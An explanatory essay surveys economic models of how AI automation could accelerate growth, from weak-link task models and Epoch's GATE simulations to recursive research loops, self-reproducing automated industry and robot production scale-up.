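Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly think that in most production the weakest task limits total output, much as a single failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 although nearly everything else on board worked. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the 2017 task model, gives computers as another example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

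Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a calculation. If machines could do without limit the tasks that now account for a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. If cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, even unlimited output from all cognitive labour would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

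The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed, which leaves everyone who had done cognitive work idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of nearly 50%, which is still small for an unlimited supply of cognitive work.

Jones and Tonetti give two arguments for an elasticity of substitution between tasks as low as 0.3. The first is that studies of capital and labour usually find values of about 0.3 to 0.7, and the value between tasks should be lower because those estimates also include firms automating tasks when wages are high. The second is that computers' share of business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0% despite enormous growth in computing power, as one would expect if computing is a poor substitute for everything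 else. But those computers could do only certain tasks, and machines that could do many new ones might have a different effect. The elasticity may also change as AI spreads. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of computer vision fitted to US data, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and falls below it as more firms automate.

Jones and Tonetti's reading of economic history supports weak links, but it also shows how much automation can raise productivity. They estimate that in American business since 1950, machines' productivity at their own tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If machines had kept improving but never taken over a new task after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Most of the benefit came from machines taking over work that people had been doing. These figures rely on ChatGPT's estimates of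 which tasks machines were doing in each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If automation went at half the estimated pace, the lower bound on the gap between machines' and workers' productivity growth drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In their simulation of the future, automation speeds up research, and research speeds up automation. If machines improve as they have in American business generally, growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. In that case, the results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task, so decades of growth data might not show which path the economy was on. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and the equations give infinite income before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks. Slides for a later talk, *A.I. and Our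 Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), raise the 2040 figure to 13%.

### Epoch's reply

A year earlier, Potlogea and Ho (2025) argued in *AI and explosive growth redux* that economists overrate these bottlenecks. They used simulations from Epoch AI's GATE model, which represents investment in AI and the automation it makes possible. Bottlenecks arise in GATE too, because its substitution parameter is $\rho = -0.65$, an elasticity of about 0.61. Yet in the simulations, world economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%.

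They then added three obstacles: AI developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who can't move to the remaining tasks. Even with these obstacles, growth was 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

Automating 30% of tasks can't keep growth at 20% for long. In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited machines for 30% of tasks would raise output to about 2.5 times what people could produce alone, if the freed workers moved to the other 70%. That is about five years of growth at 20%, after which sustaining that rate would require automating more tasks. GATE's fast growth depends on rapid automation, which requires investment far beyond anything yet seen. Potlogea and Ho themselves thought its default forecast of 23% growth in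 2027 extremely unlikely, and they acknowledge that the model leaves out robotics and the slow spread of new technology. Their simulations show that an elasticity below one doesn't rule out explosive growth, but they are poor evidence about when it might happen.

### Which assumptions divide them

The two sides differ on the elasticity, but both put it below one. The assumed pace of automation matters at least as much. Charles Jones and Korinek have since published scenarios for the American economy, with colleagues, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In their extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% that year, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and no progress in robotics. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

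| Simulation | Elasticity between tasks | Automation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 0.3 | As in US business since 1950 | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | 0.3 | As in the US computer industry | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | 0.5 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | 15% in 2030 |
| Potlogea and Ho, default | 0.61 | When AI has automated 30% of tasks | Above 20% |

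The first two rows use the same elasticity, so the whole difference between them comes from faster-improving machines. Jones and Tonetti take the pace of improvement from data that end between 2017 and 2023. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that this leaves out what the last few years have revealed about AI. He also notes that new ideas in their model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas firms would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was limiting output. Working on these weak links would automate them sooner, though it wouldn't help with a task that machines can't do at all. Coey also suggests adding a growing stock of digital workers, but the same limit applies to them.

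The other dispute is over how soon AI will take over the last tasks that people do. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused dementia patients, running kindergartens and rewiring old buildings for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The prediction assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work, where there is much less evidence of progress.

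Some tasks on that list matter more for reinvestment than others. A shortage of electricians would immediately slow the production of chips and robots, because every new data centre and factory needs wiring, while a shortage of kindergarten teachers could hold down GDP for a century without slowing that production.

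## Adding cheaper hardware and better software

In the model so far, a dollar always buys the same amount of machinery. Falling hardware prices and better software let the amount of AI work grow faster than the money invested in it. If AI also does some of the research behind these improvements, the growth rate can rise.

### What a falling price adds

Suppose the value of a company's hardware, at current prices, grows at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, and the price of computing power falls at 0.35 a year, halving every two years. The company's physical computing power then grows at 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 a year and doubles in about 13 months, while the value of its hardware takes 2.3 years to double.

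Growing the hardware's value at 0.30 a year takes more reinvestment than it seems to, because cheaper new chips also reduce the value of old ones. If chips physically wear out at 5% a year and their price falls at 0.35, the hardware loses value at 0.40 a year. For its value to grow at 0.30, the company has to reinvest 70 cents a year for every dollar of hardware. With the running example's $q$ of 0.5, the value would grow at only 0.10 and computing power at 0.45. We also can't add 0.35 to the running example's growth rate of 30%. If its 20% depreciation is all physical wear, the 30% is already the growth of the physical stock, and the value of that stock is shrinking by about 5% a year.

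The next question is what happens to the price of AI work as hardware gets cheaper. If it falls in step with the price of hardware, each dollar of hardware keeps earning the same income. If each unit of computing power keeps earning the same income instead, $q$ doubles every two years. With full reinvestment, the growth rates of computing power are:

| Year | $q$ if AI work gets cheaper too | Growth of computing power | $q$ if the price of AI work holds steady | Growth of computing power |
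|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2.80 | 2.75 |

It is plausible that the price of AI work stays steady while that work, like the first robots' work, is scarce enough to sell at human wages. Once AI work is plentiful, or its sellers compete hard, its price should fall with the cost of hardware. The right-hand side of the table therefore describes a phase that ends as AI labour spreads. By year four, computing power would be doubling every three months.

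A price decline of 0.35 isn't guaranteed either. The growth figures for 2024 and 2025 in Feedbagel's summary imply a decline of only about 0.22. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes the growth model that Potlogea and Ho used. The model starts from the price of a single H100 chip, which gives roughly $10^{18}$ calculations a year per dollar. That price holds for small orders, but if the whole world tries to expand computing capacity quickly, each additional unit costs more because the semiconductor supply chain can't grow fast enough.

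Better software improves every machine already installed, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips. *GATE* cites studies in which the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, a continuous rate of 0.52 to 0.92 per year. Adding this to 0.65 makes *effective* computing power, which counts software gains as if they were extra hardware, double every five to seven months.

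The effects of cheaper hardware and better software may not be fully separable, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest systems but only 1.5 for small ones. Some software progress may therefore be useful only if the stock of hardware grows.

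### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what falling computer prices would do to a whole economy. Output in his basic model is

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

where $M$ is ordinary computers, $K$ is all other capital and $A$ is the general level of technology. Labour $L$ is the number of people plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. While such machines cost more than they can earn, nobody builds any. Once they are cheap enough, investors build them until a dollar spent on a machine worker earns as much as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer.

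Investors could wait for a lower price, so a dollar of computers has to earn the interest rate plus the rate at which computer prices fall. If interest is 10% and prices fall at a rate of 0.35 a year, that dollar of computers must earn 45 cents a year. Each machine's earnings then fall as fast as its price, so Hanson is describing the left-hand side of the table above. Human wages fall at the same pace, because people and machines compete for the same jobs.

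Before machine workers are worth building, long-run growth is

$$g = \frac{a + \alpha n + \gamma d}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

where $a$ is the growth of general technology, $n$ is population growth and $d$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technology growing at 1%, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years ($d = 0.347$). This gives growth of 4.3%. When machines take over, labour's exponent of 0.25 moves from people to computers:

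$$g = \frac{0.01 + 0.27 \times 0.347}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} = 0.45$$

This is a continuous rate, so output grows by 57% in a year and doubles in 18 months. Output grows somewhat faster than computers improve because part of the extra output becomes new capital of every kind. The number of machine workers grows at 0.80 a year, which is the sum of output growth and the price decline. At that rate, it doubles in about ten months.

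Unlike in $g = sq - \delta$, the savings rate does not appear in either formula. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all the capital less than doubles output. Reinvestment alone therefore eventually runs into falling returns, and steady improvement in technology keeps growth going. Saving more makes the economy larger but does not make it grow faster in the long run. For the same reason, leaving out depreciation, as Hanson does, does not change his long-run rate.

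The result is very sensitive to how quickly returns fall. If the three exponents are 20% larger, they add up to 0.92 instead of 0.77, and the doubling time drops from 18 months to less than 6. Keeping some jobs for people has a smaller effect. If customers insist on human service for a fifth of the work that labour does, output doubles in 27 months.

Hanson assumes that new machines of every kind are available as soon as someone pays for them, and that computer prices keep halving every two years whatever happens in the economy. Prices could fall faster than that, since an economy ten times as productive could fund far more research, or more slowly, since past declines required a rapidly growing number of researchers and increasingly expensive factories.

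### How research creates increasing returns

A better chip design helps every chipmaker, however many there are. If an economy doubles its machines and workers, it can double its output with its existing technology. If it also doubles its research and finds better methods, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it can make growth accelerate instead of settling at a constant rate.

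The case for explosive growth in Davidson's 2021 report rests mainly on this loop. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population over the past million years. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems that can do research would restore it, because an economy can use its extra output to build more of them.

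How strong the loop is depends on how quickly good ideas run out. *GATE* describes progress in hardware, and separately in software, with the equation

$$\frac{\dot{H}}{H} = \theta H^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $H$ is the efficiency of the technology, $\dot{H}$ is its improvement per year, $I$ is research spending, and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is positive, each percentage improvement takes more research than the last. When research spending grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows $\lambda/\phi$ times as fast as spending, and this ratio is the return to research.

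Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated such returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown about three times as fast as productivity, which gives a return of about 0.32. For computer chips, performance grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, which gives a return of about 5.

If machines do all the work, growth accelerates even with the low return for the whole economy. In the running example, with full reinvestment and 20% depreciation, if research grows in line with output, each doubling of output raises technology, and with it $q$, by 25% ($2^{0.32} = 1.25$).

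| Doublings of output so far | $q$ | Continuous growth rate | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.7 years |

After about five years, output doubles in less than a year. The table overstates the speed because it assumes that discoveries arrive as soon as the research budget grows and that factories adopt them immediately. Still, it shows that a loop that is too slow for a rapid takeoff at first could become fast enough as technology improves.

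### How much automation is enough

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) drop the assumption that machines do everything. In their model, several kinds of research reinforce one another. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper, AI researchers help design better chips, and better chips make every AI system cheaper to run. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, and a standard calculation combines the loops into one number (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities). If that number is above one, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and growth accelerates.

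They estimate that automating 13% of tasks in all sectors would be enough for explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. This is a different test from growth above 30% a year.

A simplified calculation gives the same figure and shows what it depends on. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the tasks in every kind of research and in ordinary production, with an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort everywhere by $f$%. Hardware research has a return of 5 and software research has a return of about 1, so chips eventually become $5f$% better and software becomes $f$% better. Output also rises because AI does more production work and general technology improves, and after reinvestment this adds about $1.5f$% to the capital stock. Together, these changes increase AI labour by $7.5f$%, which is more than the original 1% if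 $f$ is above 13%.

| Sources of growth included | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| All of them | 13% |
| All, with chip research half as productive | 20% |
| All except better chips | 40% |
| General technology and reinvestment only | 67% |
| Reinvestment only | 100% |

Two-thirds of the total comes from chip research, so the 13% threshold depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as easily as they did over the past half-century. If they stop improving, the threshold triples. Without any research, reinvestment sustains growth only when machines can do everything, as the last row shows.

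The elasticity of one matters just as much, because it implies that AI keeps its share of income however plentiful it becomes. If labour earns 65% of income and AI does 13% of labour's tasks, AI hardware must keep earning nearly 9% of all income. In Jones and Tonetti's data, computers' share of American business income peaked at about half that. With an elasticity below one, AI's share would shrink as AI labour grew, weakening the loop. Growth could then speed up when automation reached 13% and slow down again unless automation kept advancing.

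Even if the 13% threshold is right, crossing it would make growth accelerate, but not necessarily quickly. An economy just past it might take decades to reach unusual growth rates, because the extra gain from each round would be small.

### Simulating the whole loop

To estimate takeoff speed, a model has to follow spending, research and automation year by year. Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* was an early attempt. It focuses on effective computing power, which rises with spending on AI, better chips and better software. As training runs get larger, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which speeds up hardware and software research. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it, and his median estimate was about three years. He set the model's paths for AI spending in advance, with spending growing faster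 once AI's economic potential becomes obvious.

*GATE* replaces those paths with the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides each year's output among consumption, computing hardware, other capital, and research on hardware and software to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. More AI hardware means less consumption today and more automated work later. The planner also divides computing power between training and running AI systems. Training happens once, since anyone can copy a trained system, while running a system takes computing power for as long as it works. Computing power for training and for running can partly replace each other. In an example from *GATE*, using up to a hundred times as much computing power to run a system has the same effect as training it with ten times as much.

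Without a limit on building speed, the planner would install a huge amount of hardware as soon as automation became profitable. Adjustment costs prevent this by making the cost of new hardware rise more than proportionally with the amount installed at once. For example, if the cost rises with the square of the amount, building three years' worth of hardware in one year costs nine times as much as building one year's worth, but spreading the work over three years costs only three times as much. The planner therefore spreads investment out and has a reason to fund software research, which improves existing machines without competing for chip factories. *GATE* puts similar costs on other kinds of capital and sets upper limits on the efficiency of hardware and software.

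Even with these brakes, Potlogea and Ho found very fast growth in the simulations. One reason is that, unless users switch on an uncertainty module, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each further step of automation will take. Real investors don't know this, so *GATE*'s investment path is closer to an estimate of what would be worth spending under its assumptions than to a forecast of what anyone will spend. The model also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI, which lowers its growth estimates.

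### Whether the loop is strong enough now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests a narrower loop against recent data. In this loop, AI helps researchers improve algorithms and better algorithms make AI more capable, while computing power stays fixed. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. One point on the index roughly equals the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models.

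For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each additional point of capability must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 0.065 points, so with a return of 1, the productivity gain per point must be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

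The estimated actual gain in engineers' productivity from AI is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in engineering work. In a survey Anthropic reported in 2026, its engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the fourfold figure as very likely too high and concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it appears to be getting stronger.

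Both numbers are uncertain. If engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point. But one estimate of algorithmic progress listed in the paper, which covers every stage of development, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, and the observed 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster without a matching speedup in progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

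Both figures leave out reinvestment, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a condition that includes it, in which the strengths of three routes must add up to more than one. The first is the research loop just described. In the second, more capable AI brings in more income, which pays for more training hardware and data. In the third, the income pays for hardware to run experiments and AI researchers. The paper puts no numbers on the second and third routes, partly to keep the calculation simple and partly because the larger economic loops are expected to be slower.

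A rough calculation suggests that they could matter for a single company. The paper's figures give the research loop a strength of about 0.56 (9% divided by roughly 15%, before rounding). If the same 16-point gain in capability also triples a company's revenue, and its hardware spending grows in proportion, training hardware adds about 0.45. That brings the total to almost exactly one, before counting hardware for experiments. This overstates the effect of capability, because some of the revenue growth comes from finding new customers and buying more hardware to serve them. Still, a company whose research loop is too weak to accelerate by itself could pass the threshold because its products pay for more chips.

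### The time each round takes

Ord also analyses a software loop with hardware held fixed. If doubling software efficiency lets each machine run twice as many AI researchers, progress accelerates in the standard equations when the return to research is above one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates this return at about one, so a small measurement error can change whether the equations predict acceleration.

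Ord's main objection is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and improves each year by its own square. If the improvement is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one year. If it comes in yearly rounds, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter and shorter and their lengths add up to a finite total. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AIs doing research keep doubling the speed of the computers they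 run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, become exponential once they can't get any shorter, and level off as improvements run out. The exponential phase could still be extremely fast.

The minimum length of a round varies greatly with the kind of improvement. AI can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months to put into use. Ord expects a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology to take decades. Rounds of reinvestment in hardware are also slow, because a company can't earn money from a chip until someone has built the factory to make it and the power supply to run it.

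## Finding how fast machines can build more machines

A company with enough money for a chip factory still has to wait for other factories to make the steel, concrete and machine tools. If the whole economy tries to expand at once, the output of those factories limits how fast it can grow. The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy's physical capital can grow if all output goes back into production. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

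### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose a fully automated economy makes only steel and machines. One machine in a steel mill makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. One machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel.

A workshop machine builds one machine a year, but each new machine needs 10 tonnes of steel, which takes a mill machine a quarter of a year to make. Building one machine a year therefore requires 1.25 machines, so the economy can add at most 1/1.25 = 0.8 machines a year for each machine it has. It reaches this rate only if 80% of its machines are in workshops and 20% are in mills. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the net rate falls to 0.7.

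The same result comes from two equations. Let $x_s$ be the tonnes of steel made in a year and $x_m$ the number of machines built, and ignore wear:

$$x_s = 10x_m \qquad\qquad x_m = g\left(\frac{x_s}{40} + x_m\right)$$

In the first equation, all the steel goes to the workshops. The bracket in the second equation is the number of machines in use, and multiplying it by the growth rate $g$ gives the number of new machines. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $x_m = 1.25\,g\,x_m$, so $g$ is 0.8.

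A real economy needs hundreds of these equations, one for each product. In matrix form they are

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where $x$ lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, $A$ gives the materials it uses up, $D$ the equipment it has to replace, and $B$ the equipment and buildings it has to own. The self-reproduction rate is the largest $g$ that satisfies the equation, and the $x$ that goes with it is the mix of industries that grows fastest.

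### The rate for the American economy

The numbers for $A$ come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

Binder's 2026 series on the AI industrial explosion applies the method to an automated economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reduces the official US tables for 2017 to 398 industries and matches these with government data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. It also counts the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industries depend on but don't own. It then sets consumption and foreign trade to zero, replaces workers with two new industries, robots and data centres, and leaves everything else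 as it was in 2017.

| Costs included | Plants at current hours | Plants around the clock, with normal stoppages | Plants running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy also cost more | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction also takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

These are continuous rates per year, so at 0.59 the economy doubles in 1.2 years. An automated economy would probably fall between the last two columns, since robots can work day and night but furnaces and cutting tools still need maintenance.

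The longer hours matter more than the price of robots. A lathe that runs all night makes more parts without anyone building a second lathe. But the calculation assumes that the lathe still lasts as many years. If wear increased in proportion to use, the rates in the middle column would fall by about 0.025, and those in the last column by about 0.09.

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the US economy today. Construction rises from 5% to 20% and basic metals from 0.6% to 7%. Robots and data centres together make up only about 2%, so even free labour would raise the growth rate very little.

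The US result is typical of rich countries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The rate is 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. The average is 0.54, the same as the US figure from those tables, after excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. (Ireland's rate of 1.14 reflects profits that multinationals book there without building anything.) China is missing for lack of good data. In the comments on that paper, Binder guesses that China's rate would be somewhat higher because its industries use more labour and less machinery.

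The method can miss bottlenecks because each industry in the tables is an average over many products. A single specialised part may be very hard to make in larger numbers, but this won't show up in the tables if the part is grouped into a broader category such as electronics.

### What building time costs

At ordinary growth rates, construction time adds little to the cost of a factory. With a 5% cost of capital, a two-year delay raises the factory's effective cost by about 10%. But in an economy that doubles every year, capital tied up in a half-finished factory for two years could otherwise have quadrupled.

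Suppose each unit of capital produces $q$ units of new capital a year, but everything takes $\tau$ years to build. The capital that enters service today is then the work of the smaller capital stock that existed $\tau$ years ago:

$$\frac{dK(t)}{dt} = qK(t-\tau)$$

If capital grows at a steady rate $g$, the earlier stock was smaller by a factor of $e^{-g\tau}$, so

$$g = q\,e^{-g\tau}$$

The growth rate appears on both sides because the delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. We can solve the equation by guessing $g$, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result until the number stops changing. With $q = 0.8$ and a half-year delay, $g$ settles at 0.59.

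| Delay | Growth with $q = 0.8$ | Growth with $q = 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

This simple formula comes very close to the full model. When *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies a six-month delay to both buildings and equipment, its rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58. The 0.59 in the earlier table assumes a delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and includes the higher costs of mining and energy.

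The delay for a building is about half its construction time, because materials arrive throughout the project. Most factories take one to two years to build, so a delay of six months is at the short end. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, a delay of about three months. If the delay for buildings were two years, growth would be about 0.48 per year and the economy would double every 17 months, before counting costlier mining and energy.

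Delays also reduce the growth gained from better machines. In the table, doubling $q$ doubles growth when there is no delay, but raises it by only about 40% when the delay is two years. An economy with very productive machines gains more from building them faster than from improving them further.

### Changing how things are made

American factories in 2017 were designed for expensive workers and cheap capital. In an automated economy, labor would be cheap and capital expensive, and Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once production methods adapt. His central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

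The safest gain to assume comes from removing whatever exists only for people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This alone brings the rate to 0.88 if construction is as fast as in the best current projects. Managing every plant as well as the best ones adds a little more.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy will be several times larger for nearly all of the machine's life. Finally, factories could use fewer machines and more robot workers. With all these changes, the rate is about 1.3 to 1.4.

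Old American production methods offer some evidence that such factories would work. Binder calculates that the self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with machinery. In his illustration, a steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it uses less equipment per tonne, so cheap robots would make it the better investment. The self-reproduction rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 when the model includes the other changes and uses the best method from any of five different years for each of the 97 industries that are similar enough to compare.

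The higher the figure, the less reliable it is. The estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made came from the AI model Claude and aren't based on measurements. The range of 1 to 2 also leaves out the extra cost of mining and energy, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.59. But removing offices and cabs alone is a reason to think that 2017 methods understate the possible speed.

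### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The steel-and-machine economy shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose it starts with 80 machines in mills and only 20 in workshops. It has more steel than it can use, but can build only 20 machines in the first year. If all new machines go to the workshops until the mix is right, and the economy adds them once a year, it develops like this:

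| Year | Machines in workshops | Machines in mills | Total | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 33% |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| 3 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| 4 | 320 | 80 | 400 | 80% |
| 5 | 576 | 144 | 720 | 80% |

Growth quadruples in four years even though the technology stays the same. Today's economy has the same problem, because it has many shops, houses and restaurants but few factories that make machinery.

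Binder models the transition from today's economy to the fastest-growing mix of industries. The model has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who steers investment towards that mix without letting consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need. Electricity grows much more slowly because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output, and today's manufacturers make too little of that equipment.

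With plants at current hours and no construction delays, energy output doubles in 4.3 years. The second doubling takes 1.9 years and the third 1.5, because by then the machinery industry is large enough to support faster growth. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four years. Delays slow the first doubling especially, because the economy has to build machine factories before it can build many power stations. With a one-year delay on everything, the first doubling takes 5.6 years.

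Tearing down surplus buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and a house contains little that a factory needs. The planner in this model, like the one in *GATE*, knows in advance where to invest, which makes the transition look faster than it would be. But much of the shift towards machinery could happen before automation is complete, which would shorten the transition.

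A simpler calculation shows how much the initial investment matters. Imagine a separate automated sector with capital $K$ that reinvests everything it makes and grows at its self-reproduction rate $g$. The old economy stays at a constant output $Y$ and contributes a share $i$ of it each year:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + iY$$

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after $t$ years is

$$K(t) = \frac{iY}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

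If $v$ is the capital-output ratio, the sector produces as much as the old economy once $K = vY$, which takes

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gv}{i}\right)$$

About 13% of American GDP goes into physical capital, which is roughly the most the old economy could contribute without cutting consumption. With $i = 0.13$, $g = 0.6$ and $v = 3$, roughly the US ratio, the formula gives 4.5 years. If the contribution is only 0.1% of GDP, it gives 12.5 years. Binder reports about five and twelve years. Cutting the contribution by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the sector can make up the difference in seven doublings.

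A capital-output ratio of 3 is cautious here. It implies that a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, but a sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting must produce at least 60 cents of new capital per dollar. Using 60 cents shortens the two times to 3.6 and 11.5 years. The formula leaves out construction delays and assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new sector buys, so it is best used to compare levels of investment.

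### How many robots factories could make

The transition model needs more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions by year eight. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate from the bottom up how many robots factories could deliver. They put world production of humanoid robots in 2025 at about 16,000. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, an established market of about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

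Wars offer evidence of how production responds to sudden demand. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War increased demand, and then nearly tripled each year. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but took four years to reach a large scale. In the cases most like robotics, the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar shock, output of established kinds of robot would double every 10 to 16 months.

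The first obstacle is building new factories, which can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in the West. Converting a Western car plant can take under a year. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them, which is not many by car industry standards.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

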